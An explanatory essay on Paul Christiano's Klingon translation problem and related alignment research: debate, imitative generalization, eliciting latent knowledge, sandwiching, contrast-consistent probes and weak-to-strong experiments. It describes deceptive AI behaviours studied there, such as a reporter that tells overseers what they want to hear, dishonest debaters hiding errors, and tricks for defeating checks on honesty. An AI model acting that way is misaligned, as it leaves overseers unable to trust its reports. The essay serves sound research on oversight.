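# Paul Christiano's unsupervised translation problem as a test case for intent alignment

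## The problem posed in 2020: translating a language that no judge can read

Unsupervised translation is the task of learning to translate between two languages without parallel data, meaning texts paired with their translations. Engineers mostly care about it because few translated texts exist for most pairs of human languages. In September 2020 Paul Christiano, who then worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, proposed it as a small, concrete instance of a difficulty he expected to become common, in which the people training an AI system cannot tell whether its answers report what it has learned.

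Christiano imagined that we want to translate between English and an alien language, which he called Klingon after the one in *Star Trek*. Unlike the *Star Trek* language, his Klingon has no dictionaries or fluent speakers. There is plenty of text in both languages, but nobody has matched any Klingon text to English text, and nobody speaks both languages. Someone then trains GPT, OpenAI's language model, on a mixture of the two.

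GPT learns by predicting the next word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word that might follow, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that did follow. After enough text, the model writes fluently in both languages. It could hardly predict Klingon well without learning much of what Klingon text is about, and in that loose sense it "knows" both languages. It should be able to take a sentence in one and express the same idea in the other.

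But nothing in the training rewards it for doing so. One reader suggested that suitable prompts might get the model to translate. Christiano replied that this works only if the correct translation is reasonably likely to appear in the English text. At best, the model would predict what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon, including any mistakes they would make.

The question is which training objective, meaning the score that training pushes the model to improve, would give the model an incentive to "try its best" at translating.

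Christiano wanted the model to explain Klingon to an English speaker as well as translate it, because some concepts have no translation and the model will often be unsure of a term. In those cases, it should explain what it has learned and how strongly the evidence supports it. For example, it might explain that a phrase is an idiom people use to express great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal familiar to most Klingon speakers, something like a frog, though it is not certain.

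### What the model is trying to do, and what anyone can check

The phrase "try its best" ties the case to what Christiano calls intent alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys you apples, sincerely believing you like them when you prefer oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. Likewise, writing "frog" for a creature more like a newt because the Klingon texts were unclear would not make a translator misaligned. The model would be misaligned if it had learned the right meaning but gave a different one because that one scored better.

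Christiano admitted that the definition is imprecise and that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He also warned against inferring a system's motives from the objective it was optimized for. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but humans want many other things. So even if someone found a good objective for translation, it would not determine what the trained model was trying to do. The Klingon problem arises earlier, because nobody knows how to write down a good objective.

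The reason lies in Christiano's idea of inaccessible information, which he had set out in June 2020. On his informal definition, trainers can access a piece of information either by checking it directly, using other things they have access to, or by transfer, when the simplest model that gives the answers they can check also gives this one. A model that has learned to predict the next day might, for example, also predict the next year correctly. Accessible information is the smallest set closed under these two rules, and everything outside it is inaccessible. When a reader objected that a model might transfer to false answers, Christiano replied that such cases do not count, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kilograms has not made that weight accessible.

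His main example was a model that predicts what Alice will say. Anyone can test its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak. The model may well also contain a detailed representation of what she is thinking, because thoughts help to explain speech. But nobody can check a description of her thoughts, and predicting speech doesn't require the model to produce one. To do that, it would need further machinery, a "last mile" that turns its internal representation into a statement a person can understand.

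The next word of a Klingon text is accessible information, because trainers can check a prediction against the text. Its meaning is inaccessible, since no bilingual speaker exists to check a translation and next-word prediction never requires one. Christiano called such information inaccessible because trainers need some method beyond checking answers and hoping for transfer, not because it is forever out of reach.

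### Why the existing methods fall short

Computer scientists already had methods for unsupervised translation in 2020. Christiano thought them impressive but had three complaints. First, as far as he knew, they could not lead to a model that describes its uncertainty or talks a user through a phrase that is hard to translate. Second, he saw no reason to expect them to draw on everything the model understands or to scale well, and he thought that in practice they lagged behind the models' understanding. Third, they exploit features specific to translation, and he wanted a method general enough to use on harder problems. Better translations could answer the first two complaints but not the third, because a method that works only for languages would not help with a model's hunches about medicine or investment.

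The obvious general method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and training moves the model towards the outputs they prefer. It suits tasks that people can judge but not perform. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip: an observer who could never work out the motor commands can still see whether the flip succeeded. Christiano later told Daniel Filan, in a December 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, that the method assumes the human can identify which of two behaviours is better. That assumption fails for Klingon, because a judge who knows no Klingon has no grounds for ranking two English explanations of a Klingon sentence.

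If the trainers go ahead anyway and ask their judges to reward explanations that sound plausible and coherent, they might get what Christiano's June 2020 essay called the instrumental policy. The model predicts which answer will please its trainers most and gives that one. On questions the trainers can check, this policy gives true answers, because those please them. On everything else it earns at least as much reward as honest reporting. It may also be easier to learn. What pleases the trainers is accessible information, which the model already has machinery for predicting, whereas honest reporting needs an extra step to turn what the model has learned into answers. For Klingon, the likely result is confident, fluent English with no reliable connection to the original.

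Debate was designed for questions beyond the judge's own ability. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on the claim that in this zero-sum game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, which no judge can count. A debater who lies about the total must also lie about the lower or upper half of the range. The opponent points to the false half, the liar has to split it again, and the dispute shrinks until it concerns a single number, which the judge can test.

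In one example, two debating models disagree about whether the Klingon word "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success". Christiano could not see how to break this disagreement into simpler ones. The models could cite passages containing the word, but each passage would be weak evidence, so they would have to average over many.

To illustrate how many uses a debate might need, suppose the judge starts at even odds and each use of "qapla" favours the correct reading by only 1.05 to 1. If the uses are independent, their ratios multiply, so *n* uses give odds of 1.05ⁿ to 1. Reaching 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent confidence, takes 62 uses (ln 20 / ln 1.05 ≈ 61.4, rounded up). Repeated stock phrases and passages by the same author are not independent, so a real debate would need more.

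A debate over 62 citations would be tedious, but perhaps not hopeless. The debaters could use the method from the prime number example. They would state the total weight of the evidence, split the 62 uses into two batches, and keep splitting whichever batch they disagree about. About six rounds would bring them down to one sentence. Irving and colleagues thought that narrowing a dispute this way works when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, and the logarithms of odds do add. At the last sentence, however, the judge has to decide whether it favours "great" by 1.05 to 1, as the honest debater maintains, or not at all, without being able to read it.

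To interpret a sentence containing "qapla", the debaters would have to agree on its other words. A great success may be more likely if the sentence describes a battle, but whether it does depends on other Klingon words, whose meanings are open to the same kind of dispute and no easier to settle. If these disputes reduce the weight of each citation to 1.025 to 1, the debaters need 122 uses instead of 62, and each use brings its own disputes. This regress seems more worrying than the averaging, because no method of tallying the evidence removes it.

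Christiano also had a practical doubt. To win the debate, a model would need to remember every document that shaped its sense of a word. People who translate well between Spanish and English do not have that kind of memory, and a model may not either.

A reader proposed that, instead of arguing over a single word, each debater write an entire English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would then decide which dictionary helps more in understanding a randomly chosen Klingon passage. Christiano answered that running many such debates would probably take too many resources, and that a person with a Spanish–English dictionary is still a mediocre translator. He also suggested replacing "helps in understanding" with "helps in predicting the next word", which anyone can check. Modified this way, he said, the proposal becomes the helper model he had in mind.

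Later work on debate supports his pessimism. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported trials with human debaters and judges on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. Their example was RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians can prove composite without being able to factor it. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number. As a working hypothesis, Barnes and Christiano distinguished between knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge that comes from generalizing over data. They thought debate checks the first kind, but the meaning of "qapla" belongs to the second.

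Theorists have since made progress on the hidden-error problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one model, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then show that some probability is off in a particular direction. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover does. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. However, honest provers can count on winning only with *stable* arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The case for "great success" looks unstable, because lowering each of the 62 ratios from 1.05 to 1.00 reduces the odds from 20:1 to even.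 The protocol would probably reject the argument, which is safe but leaves the word untranslated.

### Knowledge that rests on fit to data

Christiano thought the key feature of the case was the kind of knowledge the model has. It has acquired many intuitions about Klingon, and the only justification for them is that together they form a very complex hypothesis that fits the text. Scientific theories are also justified by how well they predict, but they worried him less because they are usually simple enough for people to examine. His June essay gives more troublesome examples, such as the sense that some piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. Someone with a good record of judging such things may have little defence for a particular hunch beyond that record.

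Breaking a question into simpler ones does not recover knowledge of this sort. In the interview with Filan, Christiano gave the example of the height of the Eiffel Tower, which no chain of simpler questions can establish unless someone at some point goes and looks. A language model gets the results of such observations through its training text, and may retain the fact without any way to trace it back to the evidence.

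In 2020, it was reasonable to reply that the trainers could hire better judges. GPT already had plenty of knowledge that any given contractor lacked, but most of it had come from some human, so in principle a company could find someone qualified to judge. Christiano expected this remedy to stop working as models began to generate their own knowledge, by searching over plans in realistic environments or by writing code and learning what works. No human would then have that knowledge, whatever the company paid. The Klingon case starts at that point by stipulating that there are no bilingual speakers to hire.

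He then connected this to safety with the example of a model whose advice amounts to "my intuition is that this business plan will make a lot of money." Users who ignore such advice may fall behind competitors who take it, but if they follow it, they may be able to oversee the model only by watching how its decisions turn out.

Watching outcomes makes an AI's work easier to judge. Christiano told Filan that if an AI writes his emails, he can judge an email more easily once he has seen his friend's reply, and more easily still after three years of the friendship. But the longer he waits, the more room the system has to manipulate whatever he uses as his measure. Judging by outcomes also misses whatever nobody measures. The June essay describes a company run entirely on metrics that it can easily test. Its code becomes unmaintainable, it uses up its customers' goodwill, and it stops making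 research progress, because none of these losses shows up in the tests.

Christiano was much less sure how soon any of this would matter. In the 2021 interview he said it was very unclear when AI would have to do work that humans cannot evaluate, and that AI might transform the world before then. He knew of no strategy for this kind of problem that would scale, and he thought this gave researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long been pessimistic about aligning machine learning systems, reasonable grounds for scepticism.

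When the title still called unsupervised translation a "safety problem", one early reader complained that this made it sound as if bad translations could be dangerous, when the point was presumably that translation involves difficulties parallel to those that make advanced AI dangerous. Christiano accepted the criticism and changed the wording to "(intent) alignment problem". He explained that his original title had said just "alignment problem", but that this could also be read as a reference to "aligning" two unmatched sets of text. Another commenter observed that not every intent alignment problem involves existential risk. The first reader replied, fairly, that nobody had mentioned existential risk and that some dangers fall short of it. The new title is clumsier but more accurate. The case matters even if a mistranslated Klingon sentence hurts no one, because the model could have done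 better and no one had a way to make it do so.

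## From the helper model to eliciting latent knowledge, 2020 to 2022

Christiano closed *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* with what he called a "vague hope". Judges who cannot read Klingon might learn enough from a second model to judge translations, and the Klingon text itself could show whether that model's teaching was any good. The scheme has four steps:

1. While GPT trains on Klingon text, train a helper model alongside it. The helper explains what phrases mean and supplies any background that makes the text easier to predict.
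2. Show a person a Klingon passage and ask which word comes next. The person knows no Klingon and relies on the helper.
3. Adjust the helper to make the person's predictions better.
4. Have a person use the same helper to judge proposed English translations, and train a translator on those judgments by reinforcement learning.

The first three steps need only the next word of each passage, which anyone can check. The fourth step goes from predicting text to interpreting it, and relies on a person to do so. Someone who understands an explanation well enough to predict Klingon should also be able to use it for other tasks, such as noticing a wrong translation.

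### Scoring an explanation

The idea comes from learning the prior, a proposal Christiano had published in July 2020, almost three months earlier. Any body of text is compatible with many hypotheses, and a neural network settles on one of them for reasons that have little to do with good sense, such as which is easiest for the training process to find. Learning the prior brings a person's sense of what is plausible into the choice. It looks for the Z that maximizes

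log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over all pairs (x, y) in D.

In the Klingon case, Z is all the information the helper provides, such as a dictionary with notes on grammar and customs. D is the Klingon text, split into pairs of a passage x and the word y that follows it. Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives to Z before seeing how well it predicts the text. The last term, f(y | x, Z), is the probability the person would give to y after reading x and assuming Z is true. A person can't judge billions of passages, so f is a neural network that imitates people's answers on a sample.

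Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative, so the best Z has the total closest to zero. Adding them corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the formula is Bayes' rule without its normalizing constant. The person only has to judge how plausible Z is and what it implies about one passage at a time, without absorbing the whole corpus.

The scores below are invented to show how the two terms interact.

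| Candidate for Z | log Prior(Z) | Fit to the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | −40 | −1,000 | −1,040 |
| Wrong dictionary | −38 | −1,060 | −1,098 |
| Disguised copy of the language model, if the person sees how complex it is | −400 | −950 | −1,350 |
| The same copy, if the person does not | −30 | −950 | −980 |

The wrong dictionary looks slightly more plausible than the true one but predicts the text much worse, so the scheme rejects it, as intended.

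The disguised copy is a set of instructions for calculating the next word, presented as an explanation. Anyone who follows it will predict Klingon better than they could with the true dictionary, but they won't learn what Klingon means and will be no better able to judge a translation. With these numbers, the copy loses only if the person gives it a log prior below −90. Christiano warned that if the prior is wrong, the helper "could just be another copy of GPT-Klingon", and he had no credible way to represent a prior over complex programs.

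More text makes the problem worse, because the fit term grows with the corpus and the prior does not. With eight times as much Klingon and the same accuracy per word, the true dictionary scores −8,040 and the copy scores −8,000, so the copy wins even when the person recognizes it and imposes the full penalty. A sound prior is therefore not enough. The honest explanation also has to predict nearly as well as the network, and a dictionary that a person can read probably won't.

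### Pineapples and crude priors

One reader asked what would stop the helper from giving explanations that are useful but false. Suppose a text lists fruit and the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person the word, or it could claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and the person would predict correctly either way. Another reader thought that having a person make the predictions would help a lot, since wrong meanings should lead to wrong guesses, but wondered whether this would be enough correction.

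The objective offers some protection because a single Z has to serve for the entire corpus. A helper that always states the next word must contain a predictor, and one that invents a story for every passage must contain a great many stories. Both are complicated, so they should get a low prior. But in Christiano's sketch the helper is a model that answers questions, and a person who sees only its answers about one passage may not know how complicated the model is.

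A fixed dictionary would be easier to inspect, but Christiano thought it would capture too little of the language. He conceded to the reader who had suggested debating over dictionaries that his post had been a little too pessimistic about translation, where a very crude prior might be enough. The prior would be that the helper should mostly just explain what terms mean, and people would not need strong views about which meanings are more likely. That would be enough to reject the disguised copy in the table, if people could tell that it was not explaining terms. It would not give Christiano the general method he wanted, because a model's intuitive judgments about a business plan do not come as a word list.

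### From a dictionary to an annotated network

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gave it a new name and a clearer example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). In the example, people who don't know dog breeds have to label photographs, and every husky in the labelled examples is standing on snow. Those examples fit the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, but they fit equally well the rule that a husky is any picture with many white pixels in its lower half. A network may well pick the second rule, and then it will fail on a husky standing on grass. A person finds the first far more plausible. Under Barnes's scheme, people use that rule to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate their labels, so it doesn't have to extend a rule to unfamiliar kinds of pictures by itself.

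Barnes also proposed a different form for Z, because written instructions can become hopelessly long. A blind labeller working from text alone would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes from individual pixels. Z could instead be a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The labeller runs the network, reads the notes, and can treat the low-level vision as a black box. A false note, such as one that labels the snow detector as a husky detector, could still fit the training data. But the prior now covers the notes and the wiring together, so a person can reject the note as implausible if the "husky" neuron fires because of snow and gets no input from ears, tail or coat.

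For Klingon, this would mean writing notes on what the language model's internal features stand for. Barnes left open whether any set of notes could let a person use all the knowledge in a network, and called the scheme more a research proposal than an algorithm.

Christiano first pictured Z as an enormous text, perhaps trillions of words long, that a second model would produce piece by piece and debaters could quote from. He gave up that picture in later exchanges with readers. A network's weights are already a compressed record of what it learned from the data, and Z only has to compete with those weights. He therefore expected Z to be about the same size as the weights and to reflect the network's own structure. His main reservation was that this seemed very hard and might be the original problem in another form, since people would have to understand the network to use a Z that resembles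 it.

### Two reporters with the same score

By the end of 2021, that difficulty had become a separate research problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the agenda of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit Christiano had founded. Its example is a vault that holds a diamond. A model called the predictor takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed series of actions, and predicts the rest of the recording. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video people like.

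Many of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. Some would produce a reassuring video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor could hardly forecast a doctored video correctly without representing the tampering internally. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly when they are not. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

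The *direct translator* turns the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of a diamond that is "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which description covers it. The *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person watching would believe, and gives that as its answer, regardless of where the diamond is.

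Both reporters answer yes if the diamond sits undisturbed and no if a clumsy thief grabs it in full view. They disagree only when a theft is good enough to fool the person, who then cannot supply the correct label. Their answers are identical on the training data, so they get the same score. If the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator does better because it copies the mistake.

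Preferring the simpler reporter does not always break the tie in the direct translator's favour. The direct translator only needs to locate a few human concepts inside the predictor, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator's task grows as the predictor becomes larger and stranger, while the simulator's stays the same size, so past some point the simulator is simpler. Limiting the reporter's computing time has a similar problem, although the team thought this approach more hopeful because an honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done.

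The human simulator developed from the instrumental policy in Christiano's June 2020 essay. He returned to that policy in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), where he described it as learning to "tell humans what they want to hear". He expected it to become a severe problem eventually, but not in systems like GPT-3. The shortcut that had worried him in 2020 was the reporter using the predictor's knowledge of people. Preventing this would not be enough because, as the ELK report points out, a reporter could also build its own model of human reasoning.

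### What ELK took from the Klingon case

The written record connects the two problems indirectly. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* has a section on unsupervised translation that refers back to the 2020 post. In that section, Christiano calls translation an analogy for an AI that has built up superhuman knowledge by making predictions, and he proposes an experiment with French, where bilingual speakers can check the answers. So in mid-2021 the translation case was part of his thinking about honest answers.

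The ELK report, published that December, mentions neither Klingon nor the translation post. It does say that Christiano reached its central difficulty through imitative generalization, the remedy he had hoped would work for Klingon. The term "direct translator" is not evidence of a link, because it refers to translation between two models of the world.

The parts of the two set-ups still correspond closely. The comparison in this table does not appear in the ELK report.

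| Klingon case | ELK |
|---|---|
| Language model that predicts the next word | Predictor |
| Klingon text | Camera recording |
| What a passage means | Whether the diamond is really there |
| Translator that answers in English | Reporter |
| Judge who knows no Klingon | Judge who cannot follow the actions |
| Translation that conveys what the model has learned | Direct translator's answer |
| Fluent English that merely sounds right | Human simulator's answer |

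The vault is an easier case than Klingon in two ways. First, its owners can label some situations correctly, whereas nobody can label any Klingon sentences. Second, Christiano and colleagues ask only for straight answers about things people already understand, such as diamonds and cameras. They set aside explaining new concepts, such as untranslatable idioms or unfamiliar animals, which was a large part of what Christiano wanted from a Klingon translator.

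ELK sets a stricter standard for a solution. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it fails. One plausible failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely it is. ELK warns that methods which work on today's systems might break down soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. It also describes testing ideas on paper as quicker than running experiments. However, a counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not how often real training would produce a human simulator. ELK allows that honesty might generalize without special help.

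"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also drops the assumption that the AI's concepts resemble ours, which is why imitative generalization fails in the report's game. Even if the search for Z works perfectly and finds the best predictive model, that model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". People could use it to predict the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond had gone. Likewise, the best account of Klingon might predict every word through thousands of overlapping patterns, none of which means "frog" or "success". In 2020 Christiano had worried that people would accept a bad explanation, but this problem remains even when they have the best one.

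### The contest and after

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose solutions, and its *ELK prize results* pair several types of proposal with counterexamples. One type rewards reporters whose answers vary more, for example by being harder to predict or more sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. This is appealing because a human simulator's answers are based only on the video, so they stay the same regardless of what the video doesn't show.

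A dishonest reporter can get round this by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number. It uses that number to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then describes it. Its answers vary with the internal state but carry no more information about the diamond. A Klingon translator could do the same with "qapla", writing "great success" in one passage and "minor success" in another, depending on the random number. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating honestly, this trick is also much simpler than translating honestly.

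When the ELK report came out, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. He and his collaborators were most excited about one of their vaguest approaches, which was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. They thought an honest reporter's answers would agree because they reflect the predictor's own structure, while a human simulator would have to search for a story that fits. By 2025 ARC had narrowed its interest in such explanations to the mathematical goal of estimating a neural network's average output from its weights more accurately than is possible by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. Its test cases in early 2026 were networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, far too small to learn a language.

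## Experiments with supervisors who know less, 2021 to 2026

A researcher who trained a Klingon translator could not check its translations. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later a co-author of the ELK report, suggested creating the same ignorance artificially. Her method, sandwiching, uses a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The more capable group, the experts, trains a version of the model to set the standard. Researchers then try to match that version's performance using only the less capable group, who may have any help that does not draw on the experts' knowledge.

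One of Cotra's three examples is translation. People fluent in English and French train a model to translate between the two, and researchers then try to train an equally good model with people who know only one of the languages and have at most a dictionary of the other. This makes Christiano's problem measurable, because bilingual judges can count how often the second model writes fluent English that mistranslates the French, an error its trainers won't notice.

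French is still an easier case than Klingon, partly because language models learn from text that contains many French sentences next to their English translations. A model could also get a perfect score on French by predicting what a bilingual person would say, which works as well as translating honestly. A model trained on Klingon would have no bilingual person to imitate.

Cotra wrote that discussions with Christiano had informed her thinking, and she mentioned testing imitative generalization as another way to frame such projects. Her remarks show that he influenced the proposal in general, but not that she drew on the Klingon post. For translation, she named as a precedent a 2018 machine translation paper by Lample and colleagues, who used no human feedback.

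For models that surpass every expert, she suggested giving experts and ordinary people the same assistance and comparing the models they train. If the assistance is good enough, the models should behave alike whoever trained them. Agreement would be encouraging, but a linguist and a layperson who rely on the same helper model could both accept the same wrong Klingon dictionary.

### Experiments with human judges

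Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple form of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering difficult exam questions and time-limited questions about long passages. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. Like Christiano's judge, they had to make use of help that might be wrong. But they knew the language of everything they were shown, and the experiment did not train a model on their answers.

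Nobody appears to have published Cotra's translation experiment in full. The closest study, *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish machine translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual check. Five bilingual annotators had supplied the correct answers, and half of the translations were safe.

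Participants judged each translation first without help and then with one of four aids: highlighted errors, a written assessment by a language model, a translation of the Spanish back into English, or a table of questions answered from both the original and the back-translation. Every aid except the highlights significantly improved their accuracy, and the tables helped most. The highlights and written assessments led people to abandon a correct decision more often than the other two aids did. Participants were also better at recognizing good translations than at catching bad ones, although catching bad ones is more useful for an overseer.

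As in the Klingon case, the judge in this study cannot read one of the two languages. But the two most helpful aids relied on Google Translate, an independent system that could already translate Spanish, and Klingon has no such system. If the model under test supplied its own back-translation, it could translate "great success" into the wrong Klingon phrase, translate that phrase back into "great success", and pass the check.

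### Looking for truth inside the network

Another approach uses no judge and looks for the answer in the model's internal state. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which turns each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. From each statement's activations, they subtract the average for all statements with the same ending, so that the difference between the words "yes" and "no" doesn't hide other differences.

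They then train a probe, a simple function that maps an activation to a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the "yes" and "no" versions, training minimizes the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term penalizes outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Training the probe requires no labels showing which statements are true.

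Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and probes trained on correct labels gave 83.7. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and supervised training. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA's) fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. In that case, at least, the probe was not simply repeating what the model would have said.

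Burns saw the problem as close to ELK but did not try to meet its worst-case standard. He hoped to exploit regularities that trained networks happen to have, such as storing a concept as a direction in the activations, even though a breaker in ELK's game could imagine a network without them. He also acknowledged that the results did not show how to separate what a model believes from what a human would say.

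CCS resembles the Klingon case in that the probe learns without labels. The researchers did have labels, though, and used them to interpret the probe's output as well as to measure accuracy. The loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so they reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They described a way to choose between the readings without labels in principle. Klingon adds another difficulty because the method would need statements such as "'qapla' means 'great success'". A network trained only to continue text in each language might never work out whether an English sentence about Klingon is true, which would leave no such knowledge for the probe to detect.

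Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that consistency does not pick out truth. Suppose h is 1 if a question has some yes-no property, such as containing an even number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the outputs sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by tracking any such property, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

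The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS often learned to detect which word was there, and its accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. They noted that this result would also fit a probe that only checked whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.

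Farquhar and colleagues worried more about features that represent other people's beliefs. Those beliefs are mostly consistent too, so adding more tests of logic would not exclude these features. Burns had suggested that a model would hold only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and choose between. Farquhar and colleagues expected many, because a model predicts internet text better if it tracks what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. In a Klingon model, a feature for what human scholars would conclude from the texts could pass every consistency test. Neither side had counted how many rival features a real network contains.

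### Weak models supervising strong ones

In December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the ignorant human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and then had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They trained a much larger model on those labels. To see the best that model could do, they trained another copy of it on correct answers. They hoped the large model already understood the task, so that flawed labels would be enough to show it what was wanted.

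Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student trained on its labels scores 75, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 80, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only equals its supervisor scores 0. The ratio does not show the size of the gap. Scores of 78, 79.5 and 80 also give 0.75, although the student gained only 1.5 points over its supervisor.

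The tests covered 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the reward modelling used for ChatGPT, in which a model predicts which of several replies people will prefer. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On the language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. Where the gap was widest, the median recovery rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 when the training objective also rewarded agreement with the student's own confident predictions.

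Students did poorly at reward modelling, usually recovering about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. This was the task closest to how companies train assistants, since RLHF depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Further training on the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

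The students also showed a milder version of the fault that worried Christiano. When the gap was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to copy its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the peak would have improved the result, but finding the peak requires correct answers, so Burns and colleagues counted it as cheating. Someone training a Klingon translator could see the student agreeing more and more with its supervisor but would not know when to stop.

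Burns and colleagues listed two main ways in which their set-up might be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily act as human simulators. The students in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less. Second, the students' training text probably included many of the tasks, at least indirectly, whereas superhuman knowledge may never have appeared in text. An image model trained without labels before the experiment partially answered the second concern, because it still performed well above the weaker image model that supervised it.

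The experiment reproduces the gap in knowledge between a trainer and a model, and Burns and colleagues related it to both sandwiching and ELK. But calculating any term in PGR requires the correct answers, as they admitted. They also said they had checked their methods against those answers many times during development, though they held back GPT-4 and about half the language tasks from these checks.

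The weak supervisor also knew something about each task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the supervisor must generalize well and have reasonable confidence in its labels. Someone who knows no Klingon can only guess whether a translation is right, and random guesses give the student no information about which translations are correct, however much it already knows.

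### Labels from the model itself

Researchers at Anthropic therefore tried doing without the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which has a model label a set of examples and then trains the model on its own labels. It looks for the labelling D that maximizes

α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

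Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label after seeing all the others. The constant α sets how heavily this mutual predictability is weighted relative to logical errors, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct.

Consider four claims: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests, and the reverse of each. Logic only rules out calling a claim and its reverse both true, so it allows labels that mark honesty and cheating as the harmless options. Those labels follow no single idea, which makes each hard to predict from the other. Marking lying and cheating as harmless is coherent, but it scores lower than marking honesty and correct code as harmless because the model has already learned what "harmless" means.

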